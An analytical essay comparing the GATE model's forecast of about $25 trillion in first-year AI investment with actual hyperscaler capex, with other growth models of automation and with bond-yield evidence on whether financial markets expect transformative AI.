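Epoch AI already fits other parts of GATE to data, including the starting speed of progress in chips and algorithms. It lists actual hardware spending, $200 billion, among the model's settings, but the planner can choose a completely different amount. *GATE* notes that the model produces no prices, wages or interest rates to compare with data. First-year spending is therefore one of the model's few early predictions that people can check, and such a large miss is a good reason to recalibrate the model before using its dates as forecasts.

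The level of investment alone doesn't determine how to recalibrate the model, though. A planner that gives automation a 2% chance and expects to collect all the gains spends as much as one that gives it a 20% chance and expects to collect a tenth of them. But the first planner's belief implies that fast growth almost certainly won't happen, while the second's leaves a substantial chance of it.

Fitting a model to actual spending also means assuming that investors are spending the right amount, given what they expect. Wachter and Wachter make this assumption explicitly, choosing the size of a boom in AI productivity so that the companies in their model invest as much as real ones are projected to invest in 2027. That method can't show that the world is investing too little, the possibility Potlogea and Ho want to examine. Epoch AI could publish two versions of GATE, one showing what an ideal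 planner would spend and another, fitted to actual spending, for forecasting when automation will arrive.

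## What other growth models with foresighted investors find

GATE's planner has perfect foresight and can bring automation forward by spending more. Its $25 trillion budget could depend mainly on that foresight or mainly on how much automation the spending buys. Other growth models give their decision-makers similar foresight but a different technology, so comparing them with GATE helps to separate the two effects.

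### A household that can only prepare

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) studies an economy where automation follows a fixed schedule. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can perform every task people can. The paper ranks tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them. The limit on what machines can do rises exponentially, much as chip performance has, regardless of what anyone spends. Capital can replace labour one for one in automated tasks, while the rest still need people.

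A representative household that knows the schedule chooses how much output to save. It maximises its well-being over an infinite future, discounting future well-being at 4% a year, with a coefficient of 2 for its aversion to uneven consumption. Some of the paper's results do not use this forward-looking choice. Korinek and Suh fix the saving rate at its long-run value to study long-run wages, and they also assume constant saving in their proof that automated research can lead to explosive growth.

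In their two AGI scenarios, machines can do about 61% of tasks at the start and all of them after either 20 years or 5. The dates span the range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. Near full automation, each unit of capital produces 0.5 units of output a year and loses 0.1 to wear and tear, a net return of 40%. The best long-run saving rate is then

s = (A − β − δ + ηδ) / (ηA)

where A is output per unit of capital, δ is the rate at which capital wears out, and β and η are the household's impatience and its aversion to uneven consumption, as before. With the paper's values, the household saves 56% of output and the economy grows by 18% a year.

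The household saves much less than that at the start. The table gives a rough year-by-year solution to the household's problem, using the paper's values and assuming full automation after 20 years.

| Year | Share of tasks machines can do | Share of output saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 25% |
| 5 | 71% | 36% |
| 10 | 80% | 44% |
| 15 | 90% | 53% |
| Long run | 100% | 56% |

Replacing worn-out capital already takes about 22% of output in the first year, so knowing that AGI will arrive in 20 years adds very little to saving. The household wants to own more capital by the time the net return climbs from 6% to 40%, but its preference for smooth consumption lowers saving by nearly as much. If full automation is five years away, the high returns come sooner and first-year saving rises to about 33% of output. In an economy the size of GATE's, the difference between 25% and 33% is about $9 trillion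 a year, spread over all kinds of capital.

Foresight still matters a lot later. If the household never added to its capital, full automation would raise output by only 31%, because the same machines would be spread over more tasks. Korinek and Suh prove that, whatever the household's preferences, output in their model lies between this constant-capital path and one on which capital adjusts instantly. They also suggest that computing power may earn very high returns for a while, but that investors will eventually build enough of it to bring its return down to that of other capital.

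Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues, in *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation*, isolate the effect of foresight by comparing the same AI gain when people anticipate it and when they don't. In their model, which has many industries, AI raises output, consumption and investment in both the short run and the long run. Inflation falls at first if people do not anticipate the gain, but rises immediately if they fully anticipate it, presumably because people who expect higher incomes start spending before the extra output exists. In GATE, this pressure appears only as the household's wish to consume more now.

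### A planner that can buy faster growth

The decision-maker in DICE-AI has a stronger reason to spend early, because AI investment raises the economy's growth rate. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* describes a social planner who divides world output among consumption, ordinary investment, AI investment and cutting emissions, in five-year steps from 2020, knowing how each will affect output and the climate. The planner's impatience is only 1.1% a year and its aversion to uneven consumption is 1.35, so if consumption grows by 3% a year, it requires a return of about 5%, compared with 9.35% for GATE's planner.

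AI investment builds a stock of AI capital, which produces AI output together with a fixed 0.3% of the workforce. Because the workforce share is fixed, doubling the capital raises AI output by only about 27%. AI output speeds up productivity growth, as automated research might. It also raises capital's share of income, which is how the model represents automation.

The model has two scenarios for AI. In the modest one, AI resembles earlier information technology, and income per person grows by about 2.1% a year in the second half of the century. In the transformative one, AI resembles an industrial revolution, and growth reaches 4.1% by 2100. Without AI, growth would slow to 1.8%. Even in the transformative scenario, growth is far slower than in GATE's default run.

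The best rate of AI investment, as a share of output, depends on both AI and the climate:

| Climate policy | Modest AI, 2100 | Transformative AI, 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Little effort to cut emissions | 3.25% | 5.1% |
| Warming limited to 2°C | 3.66% | 12.7% |

Climate policy raises AI investment because warming damages output and reduces the future return on AI capital. The effect is much larger with transformative AI, since faster growth also causes more emissions. With modest AI and an optimal carbon tax, the AI investment rate in 2100 is 3.64%. One sentence in the paper seems to give this figure for 2050, which looks like a mistake, because the best rate in 2050 is only about 2.1% even with no climate damage. With little climate policy it is 1.96%.

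The rate first falls and later rises because research and automation bring their benefits at different times. If AI only speeds up research, the best rate declines. The model assumes that ideas become harder to find as productivity rises, so the same AI output adds less and less to the growth rate. In the modest version, it adds only about 12% as much once productivity has doubled. Earlier discoveries also bring benefits for more years.

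If AI only automates, the best rate generally rises. Increasing capital's share in production raises output more when each worker has more capital, and that capital takes decades to accumulate. For instance, after capital per worker has doubled, adding one percentage point to capital's share raises output by 0.7 percentage points more than it did before. The planner therefore invests early for the research gains and raises the rate again later as automation becomes more rewarding.

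The planner's AI investment in 2025 can be calculated from two other results in the paper. Under an optimal carbon tax, the planner spends $0.04 trillion on cutting emissions that year, which is 0.01 times its AI investment with modest AI and 0.002 times with transformative AI. AI investment is therefore about $4 trillion with modest AI and $20 trillion with transformative AI. Because the ratios are rounded, the modest figure could be anywhere from about $2 trillion to $9 trillion, and the transformative one from $14 trillion to $30 trillion.

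Actual AI investment in 2020 was $420 billion, or 0.31% of output, by the model's figures. A planner that expects AI to be no more important than earlier information technology would spend roughly ten times that. One that expects an industrial revolution would spend nearly as much as GATE's planner, even though growth in the model stays far below GATE's.

A model can therefore produce huge early spending without GATE's account of computing power and tasks. A patient planner will also spend heavily on slower gains if they are large enough and spending can produce them. DICE-AI encourages early spending because it has no adjustment cost and starts with less than $1 trillion of AI capital, which makes the first additions very valuable. With transformative AI, its planner also invests so little in the rest of the economy at first that the capital stock there shrinks, much as it does in GATE.

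These gains are larger when the household is more patient. With the model's usual preferences, transformative AI is worth as much to the household as a permanent 86% increase in consumption, before counting climate effects. With Nicholas Stern's far more patient preferences, it is worth a 918% increase, and even modest AI is worth a 47% increase.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models a stronger feedback, in which accumulating data and capital allows machines to take over more tasks. A representative household chooses how much to save, and its optimal path can lead to full automation and output that grows without bound within a finite time. GATE's physical and technical ceilings help it avoid this. Infinite output is best read as a sign that a model omits such limits, and any early investment that is optimal in the model deserves the same suspicion.

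### When automation has to pay for itself

GATE's planner can take money for AI from anyone's income, whereas *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) examines where the savings would come from. Its economy has workers, owners of ordinary capital, and owners of artificial labour, meaning AI and robots that do work people would otherwise do. Each group saves a fixed share of its income, so learning about future automation does not change how much it saves.

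The model also assumes that the automated share of tasks must keep rising at a minimum rate. Investment has to cover this increase as well as the upkeep of machines and AI. For a given rate of increase, the cost of automating more tasks is proportional to 1 / (1 − the share already automated), so it is five times as high at 90% automation as at 50%. The paper allows the required rate to fall as automation progresses, which could keep the cost from growing without limit as the share approaches 100%.

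Edhan and Hellman define "breakaway" as the point at which savings from the income of capital and artificial labour can fund all investment in the economy, without any savings from workers. Suppose an economy produces $100 billion a year, of which capital earns $35 billion, artificial labour $15 billion and workers $50 billion. If the owners of capital and artificial labour save 40% of their income, they provide $20 billion. If investment is $23 billion, the other $3 billion must come from workers' savings. If artificial labour's income then rises to $25 billion and workers' income falls to $40 billion, the owners save $24 billion, which is enough to fund all the investment.

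Output did not rise in this example. Edhan and Hellman prove that further automation can help an economy sustain breakaway even when it lowers output, provided it shifts enough income towards artificial labour. Rising AI investment in such an economy would not be evidence that automation was making people richer.

In the last part of the model, an investor with foresight chooses how much to invest and how much to rely on workers' savings. Those savings cost more to use than the system's own, and cutting back on them quickly is also costly. An investor that foresees a fall in wages may therefore start cutting back while workers' savings still bring it a net benefit. Like GATE's planner, it prepares early, but it does so by changing who provides the money. The investor maximises savings minus costs, ignoring the household's consumption, and must keep automation advancing whether or not that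 is worthwhile. The model is therefore a poor guide to how much a well-informed society would want to invest.

### Many investors and two possible futures

*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) models many firms in a region, each of which, unlike a single planner, has to guess what the others will do. They are service firms, such as law practices and design studios, that already use generative AI. Each can keep a full team of specialists to work with the AI, or replace some of them with AI that it pays for by use.

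A firm that keeps its team earns more from each sale than one that automates, but it must pay fixed salaries, so keeping the team is profitable only if the local market is large enough. Workers spend much of their pay locally, while fees for AI leave the region, so each firm that keeps its team enlarges the market for the others. Under some conditions the region has two stable outcomes, one in which every firm keeps its team and one in which every firm automates.

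Firms can reorganise only from time to time. Suppose that keeping a team and automating are equally profitable when half the firms have full teams. If firms looked only at current profits, the initial share of firms with full teams would determine the outcome. If that share were above half, firms would rebuild their teams whenever they could, and if it were below half, they would automate.

Firms with perfect foresight also consider how large the market will be until their next chance to reorganise. In the simplest version of the model, where reorganising costs nothing, both outcomes are possible if the share of firms with full teams starts between

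x* − (1 − x*) × ρ / (r + ρ) and x* + x* × ρ / (r + ρ)

Here x* is the share at which the two choices are equally profitable, ρ is the average number of chances to reorganise per year, and r is the firms' discount rate. With x* at 50% and a discount rate of 5%, the range is as follows:

| Average time between chances to reorganise | Starting shares that allow both outcomes |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 17% to 83% |
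| 2 years | 5% to 95% |

Suppose 60% of the firms in a region have full teams. If all the firms expect the market to shrink, each automates when it can, spending falls, and the market shrinks. If they all expect it to grow, they rebuild their teams and it grows. Both paths start from the same point with the same technology, and firms' expectations turn out to be correct on both. Economists call these multiple perfect-foresight equilibria. The more weight firms give to the future, the wider the range of starting points from which either outcome is possible, so in this model foresight makes the outcome harder to predict.

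When both outcomes are stable, every firm earns more if all firms keep their teams, and workers and owners together are better off. A planner would take this into account, but might still let automation proceed if so few teams were left that rebuilding them would cost too much. Firms can end up in the worse outcome because no firm gains by rebuilding alone.

Adding small random shocks to profits can produce a single prediction where perfect foresight allows several. When reorganising is free and firms can do it very often, they keep their teams if x* is below one half and automate if it is above. Firms may then automate even where keeping every team would be stable and more profitable.

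A model with many decision-makers can still have only one possible future. This is true of *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), because a firm's best level of automation does not depend on what its rivals do. Firms automate too much even if they foresee every rival's choice, because each ignores part of the demand that its layoffs destroy. The excess grows with the number of firms.

Banerjee and Wang model staffing in one region, so we cannot use their results to estimate how much the world will invest in AI. But the same problem could arise in AI investment if new data centres were profitable only once enough businesses had reorganised around AI, and businesses waited to reorganise until they expected more data centres. Investors might then share GATE's assumptions about the technology and still spend little, because each expected the others to hold back.

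In the models that report investment figures, early AI spending is very large when a single planner foresees a large gain and can obtain it by spending money. Foresight alone has a much smaller effect.

| Model | Who decides, and what they know | What spending can change | Investment result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATE | One planner who knows the path of automation under every plan | When AI can do each task, and how many digital workers there are | 24% of world output on AI in the first year |
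| DICE-AI, modest AI | One planner who knows AI's effects on growth and the climate | Productivity growth and capital's share of income | About $4 trillion on AI in 2025, and about 2% of output in 2050 |
| DICE-AI, transformative AI | The same planner, expecting larger effects | The same, but by more | About $20 trillion on AI in 2025, and 5.1% to 12.7% of output in 2100 |
| Korinek and Suh | One household that knows a fixed automation schedule | Only the amount of capital | Total saving of 25% of output at first if AGI is 20 years away, and 56% in the long run |
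| Edhan and Hellman | Savers with fixed habits, and an investor who foresees wages | The pace of automation, above a required minimum | At least enough to maintain the system and keep automation advancing |
| Banerjee and Wang | Many firms that foresee the local market | Whether each firm keeps its team or automates | Either outcome, from the same starting point |

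## What actual AI spending implies about investors' beliefs

GATE's $25 trillion and the $381 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spent in 2025 measure different things, so the gap between them is weaker evidence about investors' beliefs than it appears.

### Making the figures comparable

GATE's $25 trillion covers the whole world and includes research on chips and algorithms as well as hardware. The $381 billion is the capital expenditure (capex) of five American firms, or their spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. It leaves out most research costs, including researchers' pay, and includes some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. In 2022, before the AI boom raised their spending, the five firms' capex was already $155 billion.

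Wachter and Wachter, who compiled these figures from company filings, also document spending that the total excludes. The AI company xAI and four firms that sell data-centre capacity spent about $41 billion in 2025. Oracle's capex leaves out the chips that its customers sometimes buy themselves for its data centres. Microsoft's $65 billion covers the twelve months to June 2025, but its quarterly results imply about $83 billion for the calendar year.

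Chip factories don't need a separate entry. The price of a chip helps pay for the factory that made it, so adding chipmakers' capex would count some of the money twice.

The total for 2025 comes to about $545 billion after correcting Microsoft's year, including the other five companies, and adding the $105 billion that GATE assumes the world was already spending on research. This total omits Chinese companies but includes spending on warehouses, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Even if the true worldwide total was $1 trillion, GATE's figure is 25 times as large.

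### The gap since 2025

The firms have since raised their spending plans. The table combines Wachter and Wachter's figures with the guidance that four of the firms gave in October 2026, which Fitzgerald (2026) collected in *Follow the CAPEX*.

| Capex, $ billions | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, forecast in June | 2026, guidance in October | 2027, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 83 | 132 | 200 | 220 | 285 |
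| Alphabet | 53 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 44 | 65 | 175 | 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 39 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 | 195 |
| Oracle | 7 | 21 | 65 | 65 (June forecast) | 105 |
| Total | 226 | 381 | 755 | 785–805 | 1,090 |

*Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a total of $828 billion for 2026. This total uses the top of each range and includes up to $88 billion from SpaceX, which now owns xAI, but leaves out Oracle. SpaceX also builds rockets and satellites, though about three-quarters of its capex in early 2026 went to AI.

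No firm had published a figure for 2027 when Wachter and Wachter made their estimates, which they based on leases, customer contracts and stated plans. In October, Amazon said it would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 and Alphabet expected a significant increase. Fitzgerald excludes Oracle because it reports on a different schedule, and thinks the other four firms will probably spend $1 trillion between them unless the industry deliberately slows down.

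| Year | Capex of the five firms | Share of a $110 trillion world economy | GATE's first-year figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $381 billion | 0.35% | 66 |
| 2026 | About $795 billion | 0.7% | 31 |
| 2027 | $1,090 billion | 1% | 23 |

The $25 trillion is for 2025 alone, and the planner may well spend more in later years, when it has more output to draw on. The falling multiples therefore do not mean that actual spending is catching up with the model's. If the firms' capex grew by 40% a year from its 2026 level, it would reach $25 trillion in about ten years.

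The spending is already very large by the standards of ordinary business investment. Wachter and Wachter compare it with the American telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, which peaked at about 1.5% of US output. The five firms' capex was equivalent to 1.2% of US output in 2025 and is forecast to reach 2.4% in 2026, although some of it goes to data centres abroad.

World growth is also far below GATE's path. The International Monetary Fund puts it at 3.5% in 2025 and forecasts 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, according to *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃* (后, 2026). GATE's default run has growth of 23% in 2027. In a $110 trillion economy, that would add about $25 trillion of output in one year, compared with about $4 trillion under the IMF's forecast.

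GATE's growth forecast was too high because it depends on spending that didn't happen, so the miss is not a second, independent failure of the model. Capacity for running AI agents recently grew 4.6-fold a year. If training runs had grown at that rate since the start of 2025, they would not reach the 230-fold increase that GATE requires for new automation until mid-2028. With realistic spending, GATE would predict little growth from automation before then, so 3% growth in 2026 is almost no evidence about whether its later predictions are right.

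AI spending adds to output while firms are building, whatever the machines later produce. The IMF counts it as a boost to demand and is unsure whether higher productivity will follow. AI spending accounted for about a fifth of US growth in the last quarter of 2025.

### Working backwards from the spending

Wachter and Wachter work in the opposite direction from GATE. They start with actual AI spending and infer what firms would have to believe for it to be worthwhile, an approach economists call revealed preference.

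Their model splits the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Output in each sector is

Y = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3)

where K is the sector's capital and z is its productivity, which in this model also includes the contribution of labour. In the AI sector, z occasionally jumps by a large factor. The jump leaves the existing chips and buildings as they were but makes them more valuable, so firms want more of them. They keep buying until the last unit only just pays for itself:

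(1/3) × (z / K)^(2/3) = r + δ

Investors require a return r of 15% a year, and a share δ of AI capital, 25%, wears out or becomes obsolete each year. The last $100 of AI capital must therefore bring in $40 a year. If z rises 2.7-fold, firms have to expand K by the same factor before the return on the last unit falls back to 40%. We can therefore infer how large a rise in z firms think has happened from how much they choose to expand K.

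The calculation then takes four steps:

1. In 2022 the firms spent $155 billion. If this only replaced the 25% of their capital that wore out, they owned $620 billion of it.
2. From 2024 to 2027 their actual and planned capex adds up to $2,452 billion, or 3.95 times that stock.
3. Suppose the jump multiplies the stock they want by m. They build up to the new level in the first year and replace what wears out in the next three. Altogether they spend 1.75m − 0.75 times the original stock.
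4. Setting this equal to 3.95 gives m = 2.69.

The October guidance for 2026 raises the answer only to 2.73. In an interview published as The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth* (2026), Jessica Wachter said some readers may have misunderstood the 2.7, which applies to AI capital, not the whole economy. The AI sector produced about 3% of output before the jump, so multiplying its output by 2.7 makes the economy about 5% larger.

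To judge what might happen next, Wachter and Wachter add a two-year window, starting in 2028, in which each year brings a 50% chance that another jump of the same size will follow. This gives three outcomes:

| Further jumps | Probability | Extra growth by 2030, in percentage points | AI sector's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5 | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20 | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58 | 39% |

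Even the first outcome is far more optimistic than economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate, based on the tasks AI can perform, that AI would raise productivity by a total of about 0.7% over ten years. The last outcome amounts to about 8 percentage points a year over seven years, still much slower than growth in GATE.

Only the 5 points come from the spending data. Jessica Wachter said the 50% yearly chance of a jump represents the fact that nobody knows, since a coin flip is the most uncertain bet. Firms in the model don't learn of the window until 2028, so their spending before then can't be used to test these odds. With the probabilities in the table, the average extra growth is about 26 points. If the chance of a jump were 10% a year, the average would fall to about 8.5 points, but spending through 2027 would be the same.

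These figures also leave out gains to the rest of the economy. In the model, AI firms keep all the profits and nobody else becomes more productive. Jessica Wachter agreed that this makes the growth estimates too low.

### How far the inference can be trusted

The estimate of 2.7 depends on several choices about measurement and behaviour. Wachter and Wachter calculate the first two rows of the next table, and the other rows use their formulas with different assumptions.

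| Assumption | Implied jump in AI productivity |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.7 times |
| AI capital loses 15% of its value a year, not 25% | 2.2 times |
| The total includes xAI and smaller data-centre firms | 2.9 times |
| The capital stock grows year by year, not all at once | 3.5 times |
| Half of the 2022 capex was unrelated to AI and continued unchanged | 4.4 times |
| Investors' required return fell from 15% to 10% | 2.2 times |
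| Each firm expects to double its share of the market | 1.3 times |

If the required return is the same before and after the jump, it does not affect the result. If it fell during the boom, firms would expand even without better technology. Wachter and Wachter think it rose, if anything, which would make the implied jump larger.

Rivalry between firms could change the answer most. Suppose five equal firms each build enough data centres to serve 40% of the market. Together they can serve 200% of it, so at least some will serve less of the market than they built for. Wachter and Wachter, like Golub, acknowledge that winner-take-all competition can cause this kind of overbuilding. To test its effect, they repeat the calculation for each firm as though it expected to be the only survivor. The implied jump ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle.

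They take this as a sign that the implied jump is high even for individual firms. But the test can't distinguish a firm that expects AI to become more productive from one that expects to take customers from its rivals, because both would want more data centres. Oracle's 6.1 may reflect its ambition to catch up with larger cloud companies more than its opinion of AI.

A firm with market power, by contrast, builds less than the technology would justify in order to keep prices high, so a given amount of spending implies a larger jump. Managers who are cautious or prefer a quiet life would have the same effect.

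Shortages matter too, because the method assumes that firms can buy as much as they want at the going price. Microsoft lowered its 2026 plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, a delay unrelated to its confidence in AI. If chipmakers and power companies could deliver faster, the firms might spend considerably more without changing their beliefs.

Managers may also be wrong. Their spending can show that they expect a jump, but the jump itself would have to appear in earnings, which Jessica Wachter said need to rise by roughly as much as productivity. She pointed out that many companies have tripled their productivity, but it would be unusual for several of the largest to do so at once.

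Earlier investors in new technology made large mistakes. EconoFact describes American railroad companies that borrowed heavily to build new lines in the nineteenth century and went bankrupt when investors stopped buying their bonds, which set off the panic of 1873. Wachter and Wachter judge the railroads more favourably because the network kept growing until 1916. Jessica Wachter likewise noted that the fibre-optic cables laid in the 1990s exceeded demand at the time but are all in use today.

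A cable laid ten years too early can still be used when customers arrive, but AI chips become obsolete much sooner, so investors have less room to build too early. Buildings and power connections last longer, but they make up only roughly a third of the cost of an AI data centre. To recover the other two-thirds, investors need paying customers within a few years.

Windfall Trust considers the firms' spending a good measure of their beliefs if one accepts the assumptions about market power and future jumps. That seems a little generous, because although the spending is good evidence that managers expect AI to earn much more than it does now, it is weak evidence for any particular number.

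### Some foresight, but no certainty

Wachter and Wachter treat all the spending up to 2027 as a response to a jump that has already happened. Firms could instead be building for one they expect. The model's formulas give the size of future jump that would justify the same 2.7-fold expansion if there had been no jump so far:

| Chance of a jump next year | Size of jump needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.7 times |
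| 50% | 4.9 times |
| 25% | 10 times |
| 10% | 33 times |

To tell these beliefs apart, we need to look at how the firms are paying for their data centres and what they expect in return.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are clearly spending ahead of the cash that AI brings in. Over the year to September 2026, they had $62 billion left over after capital expenditure, 70% less than a year earlier. In the third quarter, only Microsoft generated more cash than it invested. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some of the companies want to borrow or raise more money to keep spending.

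Meta and Alphabet are basing their spending on expectations that extend beyond this year's sales. Meta's Muse AI is expensive to run, but the company expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year and to profit once revenue is high enough. By the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, up from $332 billion six months earlier.

Much data-centre construction follows signed contracts, though. OpenAI has agreed to use about two gigawatts of Amazon's AI chips, and Anthropic up to five. Microsoft had $627 billion of contracted future business in March 2026, about twice as much as a year before. A contract lets a data-centre owner leave part of the forecasting to its customer. The owner still bears risk, because an AI company can pay only if its own revenue grows as planned, but it doesn't need to predict when AI will automate half of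 all work.

The timing of the spending is also consistent with investors repeatedly changing their minds. Capex was flat in 2022 and 2023, then rose by 51% in 2024, 69% in 2025 and roughly 100% in 2026. Wachter and Wachter note that after a single surprise, a standard model with adjustment costs predicts a burst of investment that gradually slows. Accelerating growth instead suggests that firms repeatedly received good news, or that suppliers slowly became able to deliver more. In January 2026 the four largest spenders planned to invest about $640 billion that year, and by July they planned at least $720 billion, whereas GATE's planner never revises its plan.

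The firms' stated ambitions are also modest by GATE's standards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, believes its cloud business could reach $1 trillion in annual revenue within five to ten years. GATE's planner expects more than $56 trillion a year in extra output once AI can do 30% of tasks.

Wachter and Wachter also compare the AI sector they infer from the spending with the future "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described. They interpret his description as 300 million additional workers producing $52 trillion a year, about the same as the world's current wages. The inferred sector would produce about $2.3 trillion a year after 2027. It would need roughly three more jumps to match Amodei's description, one more than their most optimistic outcome allows.

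Their model can also show how much certainty alone would add. By 2028 its firms want to own about $1.7 trillion of AI capital even if they see no further jump coming. What they invest that year depends on how likely they think another jump is in 2029:

| Chance of another jump in 2029 | AI investment in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 0% | $0.4 trillion |
| 50% | $1.7 trillion |
| 100% | $3.2 trillion |

Firms that know the future for certain invest nearly twice as much as firms facing even odds, even when expanding quickly adds no cost, but this is still only about an eighth of GATE's figure. These firms would invest $25 trillion in one year only if they were sure that AI was about to become sixteen times as productive.

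## Whether financial markets expect what the model's investor knows

Companies that build data centres may spend heavily because they expect to win customers from rivals, whatever they think about economic growth. Bond prices are a separate check on growth expectations, because they depend on the choices of pension funds, banks and households, most of which don't build AI.

### The interest rate that fast growth implies

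People who expect to be much richer soon save less or try to borrow. If everyone does this at once, too few people are willing to lend, so the real interest rate (the interest rate minus inflation) rises until lending is attractive again. GATE's default run has 23% growth in 2027, for which the Ramsey rule gives a real rate of about 38%.

The US government sells bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yields are real interest rates. The ten-year yield was 2.91% on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*. Kotok (2026) reports in *The Scott Bessent Trade* that the thirty-year yield was about 2.95% in late September.

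Part of the gap would exist even without AI. At ordinary growth of 3% a year, GATE's household requires a return about three times what these bonds pay. Its 5% rate of impatience fits returns on risky business investment better than returns on safe government debt. Economists often use milder preferences to model interest rates, with impatience of 1% and an aversion to uneven consumption of 1. With those values, the rule gives believable rates at ordinary growth but still very high ones at fast growth.

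| Growth of consumption per person | Real rate, GATE's preferences | Real rate, milder preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.9% | 3% |
| 10% | 19.5% | 11% |
| 23% | 38% | 24% |

A long-term yield also reflects average growth over the bond's life. One year of 23% growth, followed by a return to normal, would raise a ten-year yield by only 2 to 3 percentage points. In GATE, however, growth accelerates further after 2027.

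Investors could accept all of GATE's assumptions about technology and still not expect 23% growth in 2027, because they can see that the world is spending far less than the model's planner does. But they would expect new automation from about 2028 and fast growth well before a ten-year bond bought today matures in 2036, so long-term yields are the ones to check for these expectations.

### Low rates and their two readings

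In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this reasoning to ask whether investors expected transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. They added that rates would also be high if people thought AI might soon cause human extinction, because they would have little reason to save and lenders would become scarce. High rates could therefore reflect an expectation of either riches or disaster, but low rates would be evidence against both.

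Real interest rates were low in 2021 and 2022. The British government sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4% in autumn 2021, and the thirty-year real yield in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Some researchers expect advanced AI to produce growth of 30% a year, which would imply a real interest rate of 31% with the milder preferences. Real yields never exceeded 5% in the data that Chow and colleagues examined.

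Chow and colleagues offered two readings. One is that investors are well informed and transformative AI is unlikely within 30 to 50 years. The other is that investors are badly wrong, in which case anyone who knows better can profit by betting that rates will rise, or can borrow cheaply now and spend the money on something useful, such as AI safety research. They considered the first a reasonable default because so many people would gain by correcting a mistake this large. They estimated that $1 trillion or more was at stake in US government bonds alone.

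That default is weaker for AI than for most forecasts. A trader who expects explosive growth in fifteen years makes no profit until other investors agree, and may have to pay to maintain the bet in the meantime. If the growth arrives, the trader will already be rich and need the winnings less, and if AI causes extinction, there will be no winnings.

The argument also needs evidence that growth expectations move interest rates. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) compared ten-year real rates with professional forecasts of growth over the next ten years, from surveys covering 89 countries. When forecasters raised their growth forecasts, real rates tended to rise too, by an average of about half a percentage point for each extra percentage point of expected growth.

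At that ratio, growth 20 points faster for a decade would raise rates by about 11 points, which is less than the 20 or 29 that the Ramsey rule implies but would still be unmistakable. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, because the main analysis excludes cases where expected growth changed by more than half a point between consecutive surveys. Growth forecasts also explain at most a tenth of the variation in rate changes, so other causes could easily hide a modest AI effect.

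The evidence on extinction is indirect. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both results support the idea that people invest less when they expect a shorter life, but neither shows that a shared risk of death affects interest rates.

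Share prices are a poorer test. Investors might expect AI to succeed but think governments will seize the profits, or that the winner will be a company whose shares the public can't buy. Faster growth also raises the interest rate that investors use to value future profits, so it can lower a company's share price even if its profits grow.

### What bond yields did when new AI models came out

A low yield can have many causes, so another approach is to watch how yields change when news about AI arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025; revised July 2026) examines US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major new model.

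Andrews and Farboodi measured how much yields changed from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after it, then repeated this with a window of 15 days on each side. Many windows overlap because 16 of the release dates fall in 2025, so they used a regression that splits each day's change among all the releases near it. To test whether chance could explain the results, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and measured the changes around those.

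Bond yields fell, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks after the release. Yields on inflation-linked bonds also fell. Most of the decline began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside experts already had access to some of the models.

Not every release is good news about AI progress, so Andrews and Farboodi sorted them using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The typical forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. The table shows the probability of a result at least as extreme if the release dates were unrelated to yields, adjusted for the number of bonds tested.

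| Releases | 15 days each side | 30 days each side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 4% | 13% |
| 17 that brought forecasts forward | 0.7% | 4% |
| 13 that pushed forecasts back | 98% | 74% |

The evidence for the faster-progress releases is fairly strong. The result keeps the same direction when Andrews and Farboodi drop any one, two or three dates, and when they control for economic surprises and stock-market volatility. The evidence is weaker in a second test, which keeps the release dates fixed and shifts the yield series backwards and forwards in time. In that test, the chance of such an extreme result is 3% for the shorter window and 12% for the longer one.

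The simple interest-rate test predicts the opposite, because news of faster progress should raise yields. Economists have interpreted the result differently. When an earlier version covered only releases from 2023 and 2024, Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered its title's question "No". The 2026 version concludes that investors may well take transformative AI seriously, since news about AI moves the prices of bonds that have no direct connection to it.

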